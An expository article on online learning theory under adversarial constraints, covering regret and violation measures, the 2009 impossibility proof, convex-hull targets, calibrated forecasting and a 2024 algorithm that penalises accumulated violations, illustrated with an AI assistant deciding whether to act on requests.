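# Limits on keeping safety constraints when users adversarially shape an AI's environment

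## How regret and constraint violation are measured

Online learning is the part of machine-learning theory that deals with systems that learn while they act, with no separate training phase. The system makes a decision, sees how it turned out, and adjusts before making the next one. For example, an AI assistant might handle 1,000 requests in a row, choosing each time whether to act (send the email, run the script, issue the refund) or decline. Acting usually helps, but sometimes it also breaks a safety rule, for instance by leaking a private document, and the assistant learns this only afterwards. It could avoid these violations by declining every request, but then it would be useless.

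A system has low regret if it does nearly as well as the best fixed policy it could have picked with hindsight. Whether it can guarantee both low regret and low constraint violation depends largely on who decides which requests are dangerous. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves that no algorithm can guarantee both when an adversary decides. Later researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that are still possible. How far this theory applies to deployed assistants is less settled.

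Here, "adversary" means whoever sets the rewards and constraints, with no assumption that these follow a fixed distribution, and it need not imply malice. But assistants do also face malicious people. In user manipulation, the person talking to the assistant tries to get it to break its operator's rules, for example by lying about who they are. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into what the assistant reads, often a web page, email or tool output that the user did not write, to make it act against its user's or operator's wishes. The glossary entry *prompt injection* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly, as an attack that exploits how untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* explains that NIST also counts prompts typed by the user, which it calls "direct" injection.

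### The protocol

The system that chooses is the learner, and the number of rounds over which it is judged is the horizon, $T$. Each round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses an action $x_t$.
2. The adversary reveals a reward function $f_t$ and a constraint function $g_t$, which give the reward and the constraint value of every possible action in that round.
3. The learner collects the reward $f_t(x_t)$ and incurs the constraint value $g_t(x_t)$. A value at or below 0 means the action was safe. A value above 0 is a violation, and its size measures how bad the violation was.

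Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, use this set-up with rewards between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1. They allow many constraints at once; one is enough to explain the ideas. Because the learner moves first, it cannot simply look up the rule and obey it. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) draws the consequence that nobody can expect the learner to satisfy such constraints in every round, so the sensible thing is to add up the violations and try to keep the total small. (Much of the literature speaks of losses to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. This only flips signs.)

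### Regret and the two kinds of violation

Regret is the comparator's total reward minus the learner's:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x^*) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t).$$

The comparator $x^*$ is the fixed policy that would have earned the most over the rounds that actually occurred, among the policies that meet the constraints. Mannor and colleagues, and later Castiglioni and colleagues, require the comparator to meet them only on average, so that $\sum_t g_t(x^*) \le 0$. The always-safe comparator is stricter and must satisfy the constraint in every round. A stricter requirement makes the comparator weaker and therefore easier for the learner to match.

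For rule-breaking there are two sums in common use. Net violation adds up all the constraint values, and positive violation adds up only the unsafe amounts:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x_t), \qquad V_T^{+} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\{0,\, g_t(x_t)\}.$$

Take five requests. Acting earns 1 and declining earns 0. Declining always has a constraint value of −0.2, while the value of acting varies:

| Round | Constraint value of acting | What the assistant does | Reward | Constraint value incurred |
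|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | acts | 1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | +0.8 | acts | 1 | +0.8 |
| 3 | −0.6 | declines | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | +0.4 | acts | 1 | +0.4 |
| 5 | −0.4 | acts | 1 | −0.4 |

The policy "always act" would have earned 5. Its constraint values sum to −0.4, so it meets the constraint on average and is the comparator. The assistant earned 4, so its regret is 1. Its net violation is −0.6 + 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 because the negative values cancel the positive ones. Its positive violation counts only the positive values, so it is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2.

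Which sum to use depends on the kind of harm. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a radio transmitter that must keep its average power below a threshold. A quiet second offsets a loud one, so net violation is the right measure. It is the wrong measure for leaked documents, because fifty careful replies cannot undo a leak. In *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, Yuan and Lamperski (2018) objected to net violation because strictly safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones. They bounded both the sum of the positive parts and the sum of their squares. The squared sum gives large breaches more weight: one breach of 0.8 adds 0.64, while eight breaches of 0.1 add 0.08 in total.

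*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) notes that under positive violation, a learner cannot make up for bad early episodes by playing very safely later. The algorithm of Castiglioni and colleagues does compensate in this way, using net violation. When net violation passes a threshold, the algorithm enters a recovery phase in which it ignores reward and plays safe until the end. An algorithm can therefore have low net violation despite a long unsafe stretch near the start. Positive violation is never smaller than net violation, so an upper bound on it also bounds net violation, and it is the better measure for most safety purposes.

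### What "sublinear" means

The usual goal is for regret and violation to be sublinear, that is, to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average per round tends to zero. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, calls an algorithm "no-regret" when its regret is sublinear in this sense. The standard rate is "order $\sqrt{T}$", meaning at most some constant times the square root of $T$. Leaving the constant out:

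| Growth of the total | Total at T = 1,000 | Per round | Total at T = 1,000,000 | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 32 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| $T^{3/4}$ | 178 | 0.178 | 31,623 | 0.032 |
| $0.05\,T$ (linear) | 50 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

If a learner's regret grows linearly, its average regret per round never tends to zero, however long it runs. Sublinear regret guarantees that the average tends to zero in the long run, but the guarantee can be weak over short runs. At 1,000 rounds, the $T^{3/4}$ row is worse than the linear one. The total also keeps growing. A positive violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows about 1,000 units of harm over a million rounds, and the bound does not rule out very bad single rounds. An average that tends to zero therefore gives little assurance when one violation would be a catastrophe.

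### Mixed actions and the safety margin

A learner can also randomise by choosing a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over actions, such as "act with probability 0.2, otherwise decline". Its reward and constraint value are the expected values under that distribution.

Learners randomise partly to stop the adversary from reacting to their choice of action. Orabona illustrates this with two actions. Suppose the adversary knows which action the learner will take each round, and assigns a loss of 1 to that action and 0 to the other. After $T$ rounds the learner has lost $T$. The two actions' losses add up to $T$, so one of them, played throughout, would have lost at most $T/2$. The learner's regret is therefore at least $T/2$, or 500 over 1,000 rounds, whatever it does. This attack no longer works if the learner draws its action at random and the adversary must set the losses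 without seeing the draw, even if the adversary knows the probabilities.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* that the comparator may need to randomise too, because constraints can rule out the pure actions that would otherwise be best. In the example of the five requests, if the comparator must be safe in every round, the constraint binds in round 2, where acting with probability $p$ has an expected constraint value of $0.8p - 0.2(1-p) = p - 0.2$. So $p$ can be at most 0.2, and the best always-safe comparator acts one time in five and earns 1 in expectation. Against it the assistant's regret is 1 − 4 = −3. The same five decisions count as a shortfall of 1 or a surplus of 3, depending on the comparator, so a regret bound means little unless the comparator is known.

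"Safe in every round" here means safe in expectation. In round 2 the mixed comparator still acts one time in five, and whenever it does, the violation is the full 0.8. Stradi and colleagues compute positive violation from the probabilities rather than the action drawn, because even the optimal mixed policy could accumulate linear violation if the actions drawn were counted. This convention is reasonable for proving theorems, but it can miss individual incidents.

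Many results also assume some slack. The safety margin $\rho$ is the largest amount by which some fixed policy satisfies every constraint in every round:

$$\rho = \max_{x}\ \min_{t}\ -g_t(x).$$

In the example, "always decline" has a margin of 0.2 throughout, and no mixture does better, so $\rho = 0.2$. The assumption that $\rho$ is above zero is called Slater's condition. (When constraints come from a fixed distribution, the margin is usually defined in expectation.) The size of the margin also matters. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* that the violation bound for the 2017 algorithm of Hao Yu, Michael Neely and Xiaohan Wei is of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds the bound is 5,000 if $\rho$ is 0.2. If $\rho$ is 0.001, it is 1,000,000, or a whole unit per round, which makes it useless. A learner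 facing an adversary also cannot work out $\rho$ as it goes because, as Castiglioni and colleagues observe, the margin may look large in the early rounds and shrink later.

### What the learner sees, and where the constraints come from

Under full feedback, the learner observes all of $f_t$ and $g_t$ after each round, including their values for actions it did not take. Under bandit feedback, it observes only the reward and constraint value of the action it took. In round 3 of the example, the assistant declined a request that was safe. It would learn this under full feedback but not under bandit feedback, so an assistant that has become too cautious could stay that way for lack of evidence. Some cases fall in between, such as the spam filter Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions in the foreword to Orabona's book, which receives user feedback only on the emails it let through.

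Constraints can be stochastic or adversarial. Stochastic constraints are independent draws $g_t$ from one fixed but unknown distribution, so past rounds are evidence about future ones. With adversarial constraints, each $g_t$ may be anything, and the adversary may base it on what the learner has done so far. Rewards can also be stochastic or adversarial, and a common setting pairs adversarial rewards with stochastic constraints.

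### Regret without constraints

When regret is the only measure, a learner can drive its average regret to zero even against an adversary who changes the pattern as soon as the learner has found it. The statistician James Hannan showed this in 1957 for repeated games in which the player has no prior knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Gilliland's thesis, *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, gives the rate in Hannan's results as order $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round, or order $\sqrt{T}$ in total.

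In a later method, which Orabona analyses, the learner starts with an equal weight on each of $d$ actions. Every round it draws an action with probability proportional to its weight, observes the losses of all the actions, and multiplies each action's weight by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$, so that actions that did badly become less likely. With losses between 0 and 1 and a step size of $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln d / T}$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln d}$. For two actions, this bound is about 37 over 1,000 rounds and 1,177 over a million. With 1,000 actions, the bound for 1,000 rounds rises only to about 118.

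The method can keep regret low without predicting the adversary. Regret compares the learner with a single fixed policy, and the best fixed policy so far tends to settle as rounds accumulate, because each new round is a smaller share of the total. In Orabona's introductory example, the learner tries to guess a number between 0 and 1 each round, and its loss is the squared error. If it always guesses the average of the numbers seen so far, its guess moves by at most about $1/t$ in round $t$, and its regret stays below $4 + 4\ln T$, about 59 after a million rounds, whatever numbers the adversary picks. Squared error allows unusually low regret. In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, a known lower bound that Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze restate in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*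 (2026).

Constraints alone do not prevent this. If the constraint is fixed and known in advance, the learner can replace each choice with the nearest permitted one before playing it. Yuan and Lamperski credit this method to Martin Zinkevich's 2003 work, and under standard conditions it has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and no violations. If the constraints are unknown but stochastic, the learner has to make some mistakes to learn them, but Yu and colleagues obtain expected regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and expected net violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$, with adversarial rewards and without assuming a safety margin. Difficulties arise when the adversary also controls the constraints and the comparator has to meet them only on average.

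## The proof of 2006–2009 that regret and violation cannot both stay low

If a constraint only has to hold on average, whether an unsafe action now breaks it depends on how many safe rounds come later. An adversary can exploit this because the learner must act before it knows what the later rounds will be. The simplest demonstration is a game with two possible endings, called the two-branch example here. This illustration does not appear in the original papers, whose own game is described after it.

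### The two-branch example

An assistant handles $T$ requests. Acting on a request earns 1 and holding earns 0. Holding always has a constraint value of $-\rho$, which makes $\rho$ the safety margin. Acting has a value of +1 throughout the first half. In the second half, its value depends on which branch the adversary takes:

| | First half | Second half, branch A | Second half, branch B |
|---|---|---|---|
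| Acting | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Holding | −ρ | −ρ | −ρ |

The branches are identical for the first $T/2$ rounds, so the learner cannot treat them differently during those rounds. Let $a$ be the fraction of those rounds in which it acts, or the expected fraction if it randomises.

Suppose the adversary takes branch B. The learner keeps its net violation lowest by holding for the whole second half, so

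$$V_B \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2}\big[a - \rho(1-a)\big] - \frac{T}{2}\rho \;=\; \frac{T}{2}\big[(1+\rho)a - 2\rho\big].$$

The net violation can be sublinear only if the last bracket is negative or close to zero, which requires $a$ to be at most about $2\rho/(1+\rho)$.

Now suppose the adversary takes branch A. The policy "always act" has a constraint value of +1 for half the rounds and −1 for the other half. The sum is 0, so the policy meets the constraint on average, and it earns $T$. The learner earns at most $aT/2$ in the first half and $T/2$ in the second. Its regret is therefore

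$$R_A \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2}(1-a) \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where the last step uses the limit on $a$ from branch B. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the learner can act in at most a third of the first half, and its regret in branch A is at least 333. The bound grows in proportion to $T$, so over a million rounds it is about 333,000.

The learner can choose where to take the loss, but it cannot avoid it:

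| Share of the first half spent acting | Lowest possible regret in A | Lowest possible net violation in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | −200 |
| 1/3 | 333 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 167 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 400 |

In general, $(1+\rho)R_A + V_B$ is at least $(1-\rho)T/2$, or 400 with these numbers. Neither randomising nor full feedback helps the learner. The adversary does not have to watch the learner, because it can write down both sequences in advance and the learner must do badly on at least one of them.

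Without constraints, the best fixed policy tends to settle as rounds accumulate, but here it does not. After 500 rounds, the best fixed policy that meets the constraint acts one time in six and would have earned 83. After 1,000 rounds of branch A, the best such policy acts every round and would have earned 1,000. The benchmark therefore rises by 917 in the second 500 rounds, when no learner could earn more than 500.

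Measuring positive violation is worse for the learner, because $a$ must then tend to zero and the regret in branch A is at least about 500.

*No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) gives a closely related example. Its two sequences also agree for the first half, with acting at +1 and holding at −ρ. But in its first sequence, acting earns nothing in the second half, so a learner that was cautious early has no later reward to reduce its loss. In its second sequence, holding adds almost no margin in the second half, so the learner cannot make up for early violations by holding later. This lowers the limit on early acting to about $\rho/(1+\rho)$, or one sixth when $\rho = 0.2$. The paper uses this construction to find the largest fraction of the best reward that a learner can guarantee.

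### The original game

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Online Learning with Constraints*, first proved the impossibility. Mannor and colleagues gave the fuller version in 2009 and added experiments. In their model, the learner picks a row of a table while the adversary, which they call Nature, picks a column. Each cell gives the reward and then the constraint value. (The paper numbers the rows and columns. The names here are for readability.)

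| | Benign round | Dangerous round |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Hold | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

Acting always earns more than holding, but it is unsafe in dangerous rounds. Let $q$ be the fraction of rounds that are dangerous, and consider a fixed policy that acts with probability $\alpha$. Its average constraint value is $2\alpha q - 1$. If at most half the rounds are dangerous, the policy can act every time and earn 1 per round. Beyond that point the constraint limits $\alpha$ to $1/(2q)$. The best average reward in hindsight is therefore

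$$r^*(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \le 1/2,\\[4pt] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{1}{2q} - q & \text{if } q > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

For example, if three quarters of the rounds are dangerous, the best fixed policy acts two thirds of the time and earns 0.417 per round. If every round is dangerous, it acts half the time and earns 0.

Mannor and colleagues call a reward function attainable if some learner can earn at least that much on average, up to an error that vanishes, while its average constraint value tends to zero or below. The learner has to manage this against every adversary. If $r^*$ were attainable, a learner could have sublinear regret and sublinear net violation together. They show that it is not attainable by giving the adversary this strategy:

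1. Choose dangerous rounds, at least one, until the learner's overall share of acting is 3/4 or less.
2. Then choose benign rounds for as long as step 1 has just lasted, and return to step 1.

The adversary may get stuck in step 1. Then nearly all rounds are dangerous in the long run, yet the learner still acts more than three quarters of the time. Its average constraint value stays at about 1/2 or above, so its net violation grows linearly.

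Otherwise the adversary completes step 2 infinitely often. Each time it does, exactly half of the rounds so far have been dangerous, so the benchmark $r^*$ is 1. Let $s$ be the round in which the last dangerous phase ended and $t$ the round in which the benign phase after it ended. By round $s$, the learner had acted at most $3s/4$ times. Even if it acted in every benign round since, its total is at most

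$$\frac{3s}{4} + (t - s) \;=\; t - \frac{s}{4} \;\le\; \frac{7t}{8}.$$

The last step holds because the benign phase was no longer than $s$, so $t$ is at most $2s$. The learner earns reward only by acting, so its average reward is at most 7/8 when the benchmark is 1. Its regret is therefore at least $t/8$, and this keeps happening however long the game lasts.

For example, suppose a learner acts in the first 300 rounds, all of them dangerous, and holds for the next 100. Its share of acting is now 3/4, so the adversary switches to 400 benign rounds, and the learner acts in all of them. After 800 rounds it has earned 300 − 100 + 400 = 600, while "always act" would have earned 800. The proof's upper bound on the learner's reward is 700, because it ignores the reward lost by holding in dangerous rounds.

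Unlike the two-branch adversary, this one reacts to the learner and does not need to know when the game will end. In the original game, the conflict also remains despite a large safety margin. Holding has a constraint value of −1 in every round, so $\rho = 1$, and at that value the two-branch bound falls to zero. The two-branch learner only has to bring its average constraint value down to zero by a known final round, so with a margin of 1 it can act throughout the first half and make up for it later. The original game has no final round, and the average has to stay near zero or below at every late stage.

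### The best guarantee that remains

The proof depends on the shape of $r^*$. Without a constraint, the best reward in hindsight is always a convex function of $q$, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. It is convex because each fixed policy's average reward is a straight line in $q$, and the maximum of several straight lines is convex. With a constraint, the set of permitted policies can change with $q$, so $r^*$ may not be convex. In the original game, $r^*$ stays at 1 until $q = 1/2$ and then falls to 0, so it rises above the line joining its ends. The adversary can keep the learner from getting the reward above that line by moving back and forth between the ends.

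Mannor and colleagues therefore propose a lower target, the closed convex hull of $r^*$. This is essentially the highest convex function that never exceeds $r^*$ ("closed" ensures that it is also continuous at the edges). In the original game it is the straight line $1 - q$:

| Fraction of dangerous rounds | Best reward in hindsight, $r^*$ | Convex hull, $1-q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
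| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Where $r^*$ is 1, the learner may be able to guarantee only half of it.

To show that the hull is attainable, Mannor and colleagues use a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956 about games with several payoffs at once. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (Bernstein and Shimkin, 2013) sets out the theorem's conditions. Suppose the learner wants its average payoffs to end up in a target set. If the set is closed and convex, the learner can achieve this exactly when, for every fixed mix of the adversary's actions, it has a reply whose expected payoffs lie in the set. If the set is not convex, having such replies is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

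In the constrained game, the payoffs to track are the reward, the constraint value and the frequency of each adversary action. The policy that earns $r^*(q)$ is a suitable reply to each $q$. But the set of points on or above the graph of $r^*$ is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it. Replacing $r^*$ by its hull makes the set convex, and the same replies still work because they earn at least as much as the hull requires. The argument assumes that the learner can meet the constraint against any fixed mix. Otherwise, the adversary could repeat a mix that makes a violation unavoidable.

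With a single constraint, Mannor and colleagues prove that no continuous function above the hull is attainable. The adversary splits the game into phases, starting with those in which a little extra violation would add the most reward. In the original game, the dangerous rounds come first and the benign rounds second. If the learner acts more in the dangerous phase, planning to make up for it later, it breaks the constraint at the moment the phases switch. Playing safe early to save slack doesn't help either, because the learner can already act in every benign round. It does best by meeting the constraint exactly in the dangerous phase, where it earns 0 per round, and then earning 1 per round in the benign phase. Its average reward is 1/2, which matches the hull.

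The same calculation applies to the rewards and constraint values of the two-branch example. With $\rho = 0.2$ and half the rounds dangerous, the hull is about 0.52 per round, or 522 over 1,000 rounds, against a benchmark of 1,000. The learner that acted in a third of the first half earned 667 in branch A, but its net violation reached 100 by round 500 before it made up for it. The hull has to hold for a learner that stays near balance throughout, and for every order of rounds. The adversary does more damage by mixing about 191 benign rounds in with the 500 dangerous ones and leaving the other 309 to the end than by presenting the dangerous rounds in a solid block.

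The tightness proof requires ranking the phases by a single number, the reward gained from extra violation. With several constraints there is no single ranking, and Mannor and colleagues left open whether the hull is still the best possible. *Approachability in Unknown Games* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2014) studied a wider class of problems with several objectives, in which the learner need not know the game's structure. There too, the best target in hindsight is generally out of reach, but a convex version of it is attainable. The paper also showed that a learner in this setting can sometimes do better than the convex version.

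### Reaching the hull with calibrated forecasts

Blackwell's theorem shows that a suitable learner exists, but it does not give an efficient way to compute each move. Mannor and colleagues also describe an explicit strategy, in which the learner forecasts what the adversary will do and then plays the best permitted reply. The forecasts have to be calibrated, so that among the rounds forecast to be dangerous with probability 70%, about 70% turn out to be dangerous, and likewise for every other forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra introduced calibrated forecasts into game theory in 1997. A forecaster who randomises can produce them even against an adversary.

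In the original game, the learner always acts when the forecast probability of danger is 50% or less. When the forecast is 75% it acts with probability 2/3, and when the forecast is 100% it acts with probability 1/2. To see why this works, group the rounds by forecast:

1. Within each group, the actual frequency of danger is close to the forecast. The learner's reply therefore meets the constraint on average and earns about $r^*$ at that forecast.
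2. Because the constraint holds within every group, it also holds over the whole game.
3. The total reward is an average of values of $r^*$. By the definition of the hull, this average is at least the hull's value at the overall frequency of danger.

The learner's reward depends on how predictable the order of the rounds is. Suppose 500 rounds are dangerous and 500 are benign. If they arrive in random order, calibrated forecasts will be near 50%, so the learner acts almost every time and earns nearly 1,000. If all the dangerous rounds come first, a forecaster that follows the pattern will forecast danger in the first half and safety in the second, so the learner earns about 0 in the first half and 500 in the second. The better forecasts reduce its reward by about 500 because they make it obey the constraint separately in each half. The comparator earns 1,000 in both cases because its reward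 depends only on the total numbers of dangerous and benign rounds.

Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient method for calibration, and the approximate schemes needed exponential computation in each round. They were also unsure how fast a learner could converge. Blackwell's approach gave an error of order $T^{-1/3}$ per round, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for regret without constraints, and calibrated play might converge even more slowly.

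Later work looked for less demanding ways to reply to a forecast or a hypothetical action. Bernstein and Shimkin avoid forecasting. In each round, their algorithm computes a reply to one chosen mix of the adversary's actions, and the distance between the average payoffs and the target set shrinks at order $T^{-1/2}$. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints*, keep the forecasts but only require them to be unbiased over the rounds in which the learner makes the same decision. This gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, which full calibration cannot achieve, although their comparator is the weaker, always-safe one. Full calibration is still a theoretical tool, and *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026) describes replying to calibrated forecasts as a classical algorithm for this kind of problem.

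Mannor and colleagues' experiments used methods that needed less computation but lacked the full guarantee. The task was to save power by putting a computer's processor to sleep, subject to a limit on how often an interrupt (a request for the processor's attention) arrived while it was asleep. They ran two algorithms on a 90-minute record of simulated Windows use with more than 500,000 interrupts. One algorithm forecast the next interrupt, giving more weight to recent rounds. The other weighted its actions by their rewards and penalties, and doubled or halved the importance of the penalty depending on whether the limit was currently exceeded. For the same average penalty, the forecasting method saved more power. But the record came from a standard benchmark of ordinary use, so the result is little evidence of how either method would perform against an adversary.

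### When there is no conflict

Mannor and colleagues identify two cases in which the learner can attain $r^*$ itself. In one, only the learner's action affects the constraint value. For instance, an assistant might be allowed to use an expensive tool in at most half of its requests, at a fixed cost per use. The adversary can still vary how useful the tool is but cannot change which policies are permitted. The best reward in hindsight is then a maximum over a fixed set of policies, so it is convex, just as it is without constraints.

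In the other case, only the adversary affects the constraint value. If the learner can always meet the constraint, then every action meets it, so the learner can ignore the constraint and minimise regret.

The conflict can therefore arise only when the constraint value depends on what both sides do, for example when holding is safe and the danger of acting varies from request to request. A rule against leaking documents works this way, because the safety of sending a file depends on who is asking and what the file contains. Even then, a conflict is not certain. If the limit on the average constraint value in the original game were 1 instead of 0, no policy could exceed it, and the learner could act every time.

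### Why seeing the current round does not help

Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith (2022) prove in *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* that the impossibility holds even if the learner sees each round's reward and constraint functions before choosing its action. This case is relevant to an AI assistant, which can often read a request, and perhaps judge whether it is dangerous, before it acts.

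Their proof adapts the 2009 strategy. In each round, the learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly it acts. In a benign round it earns $x$ with a constraint value of −1, and in a dangerous round it earns $2x$ with a constraint value of $2x - 1$. The adversary chooses dangerous rounds until the average of the learner's past choices falls below 3/4, and then chooses equally many benign ones. As before, either the regret or the net violation is at least $t/8$ at infinitely many rounds $t$. The adversary decides each round using only the learner's earlier choices, so the proof still works if the adversary reveals the round before the learner moves.

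In the first half of the two-branch example, the learner already knows that acting has a constraint value of +1. It does not know whether the second half will offset the violations, and seeing the current round does not reveal this, so the minimum regret in branch A is still 333. If the learner could see $k$ rounds beyond the current one, it would discover the branch $k$ rounds sooner, and the bound would fall to $333 - k$, or 323 for ten rounds. To remove the bound altogether, the learner would have to see about a third of the game in advance, however long the game is.

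A learner that sees the current round can easily avoid violations by holding whenever acting is unsafe. In branch A, it would hold for 500 rounds, act for 500, and never break the rule. Its regret would still be 500, because the comparator "always act" is allowed to break the rule 500 times in the first half and offset this in the second. Allowing such offsets is reasonable for average power use, but not for leaked documents.

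## From 2012: comparing the learner with a policy that is safe throughout

If a safe reply cannot make up for a leaked document, the comparator should not be allowed to offset violations with safe rounds either. The always-safe comparator cannot do this because it must meet the constraint in expectation in every round. In branch A of the two-branch example, with $T = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.2$, a policy that acts with probability $p$ has an expected constraint value of $1.2p - 0.2$ in each of the first 500 rounds. It is safe throughout only if $p$ is at most 1/6, so the best always-safe policy earns 167, compared with 1,000 for the comparator that only had to be safe on average.

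The impossibility disappears with this comparator, because "always act" can no longer become a permitted policy again and make the benchmark jump. Each round can rule out policies but never readmit them, so any policy permitted at the end was permitted throughout.

*Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2016) measures regret against the best decision that satisfies all the constraints. It also adapts the game of Mannor and colleagues to prove that regret against the long-term comparator can grow linearly.

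### From fixed to changing constraints

This line of work began with *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2012), which assumes constraints that are known in advance and never change. In that case the two comparators are the same, because $T\,g(x^*) \le 0$ exactly when $g(x^*) \le 0$. Projection, which moves each choice to the nearest permitted one, can take a lot of computation, so the paper's method allows violations in individual rounds to reduce the computation per step. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its violation is of order $T^{3/4}$. In a variant, the learner aims for a slightly tighter constraint, $g(x) \le -\gamma$, and the slack offsets its mistakes. This removes the violation in the long run but raises the regret to order $T^{3/4}$.

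When the constraints change, the choice of comparator matters. In 2017 Michael Neely and Hao Yu obtained regret and violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ against an always-safe comparator, but they assumed a safety margin. In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze (2024) point out that this assumption excludes constraint functions that are never negative, such as $\max\{0, g_t\}$, so the result does not carry over to positive violation. In 2022 Guo and colleagues needed no margin and obtained regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violation of order $T^{3/4}$, but the learner had to solve a convex optimisation problem in every round.

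### Penalising violations more as they accumulate

In 2024, Sinha and Vaze reduced the violation to nearly order $\sqrt{T}$ with an algorithm that takes one gradient step per round. The algorithm keeps a running total of past violations and gives the constraint more weight as the total grows.

The algorithm works with losses, so let $\ell_t = -f_t$. The set of actions $X$ must be convex, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two actions in it. The functions $\ell_t$ and $g_t$ must also be convex, with slopes of at most $G$. In the two-branch example, the action is the probability of acting, so $D = 1$. The steepest function is the constraint in the first half, so $G = 1.2$.

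To simplify the algebra, divide everything by $2GD$ and replace negative constraint values by 0:

$$\tilde\ell_t = \frac{\ell_t}{2GD}, \qquad \tilde g_t = \frac{\max\{0, g_t\}}{2GD}.$$

Set $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$ and start with $Q_0 = 0$. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It plays $x_t$ and observes $\ell_t$ and $g_t$.
2. It adds the new violation to the running total: $Q_t = Q_{t-1} + \tilde g_t(x_t)$.
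3. It forms a surrogate loss, $L_t(x) = \tilde\ell_t(x) + w_t\,\tilde g_t(x)$, in which the weight on the constraint is $w_t = \lambda e^{\lambda Q_t}$.
4. It takes a step that reduces the surrogate loss, $x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta_t \nabla L_t(x_t)\big)$, where $\Pi_X$ moves a point outside $X$ to the nearest point in $X$.

The step size is $\eta_t = D/\sqrt{2\sum_{s\le t}\|\nabla L_s(x_s)\|^2}$, so the steps get smaller as gradients accumulate.

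The proof tracks the quantity $\Phi(Q_t)$, where $\Phi(q) = e^{\lambda q} - 1$. The weight $w_t$ is the slope of $\Phi$ at $Q_t$. Since $\Phi$ is convex,

$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) \;\le\; w_t\,\tilde g_t(x_t).$$

**The comparator's safety in every round is used here.** If $x^*$ is always safe, then $\tilde g_t(x^*) = 0$ in every round, so its surrogate loss is just its ordinary loss: $L_t(x^*) = \tilde\ell_t(x^*)$. Adding $\tilde\ell_t(x_t) - \tilde\ell_t(x^*)$ to both sides of the inequality gives

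$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) + \tilde\ell_t(x_t) - \tilde\ell_t(x^*) \;\le\; L_t(x_t) - L_t(x^*).$$

Summing over all rounds, and writing $\tilde R_T$ for the rescaled regret,

$$\Phi(Q_T) + \tilde R_T \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L_t(x_t) - L_t(x^*)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the regret of gradient descent on the surrogate losses, a problem with no changing constraints. A standard theorem bounds it by $\sqrt2\,D\sqrt{\sum_t \|\nabla L_t(x_t)\|^2}$. After the rescaling, each gradient has length at most $(1 + w_t)/(2D)$. The weights never fall, so the bound is at most $\sqrt{T} + w_T\sqrt{T}$, and the choice of $\lambda$ makes the last term equal to $\tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_T}$. Rearranging,

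$$\tilde R_T + \tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_T} \;\le\; \sqrt{T} + 1.$$

Both guarantees follow from this inequality. The exponential is positive, so $\tilde R_T \le \sqrt{T} + 1$. For the violation, note that the rescaled losses of two actions differ by at most 1/2, so $\tilde R_T$ is at least $-T/2$. The exponential can therefore be at most about $T$, and taking logarithms bounds $Q_T$ by $2\sqrt{T}\ln(2 + 4T)$. In the original units,

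$$R_T \le 2GD(\sqrt{T} + 1), \qquad V_T^{+} \le 4GD\sqrt{T}\,\ln(2 + 4T).$$

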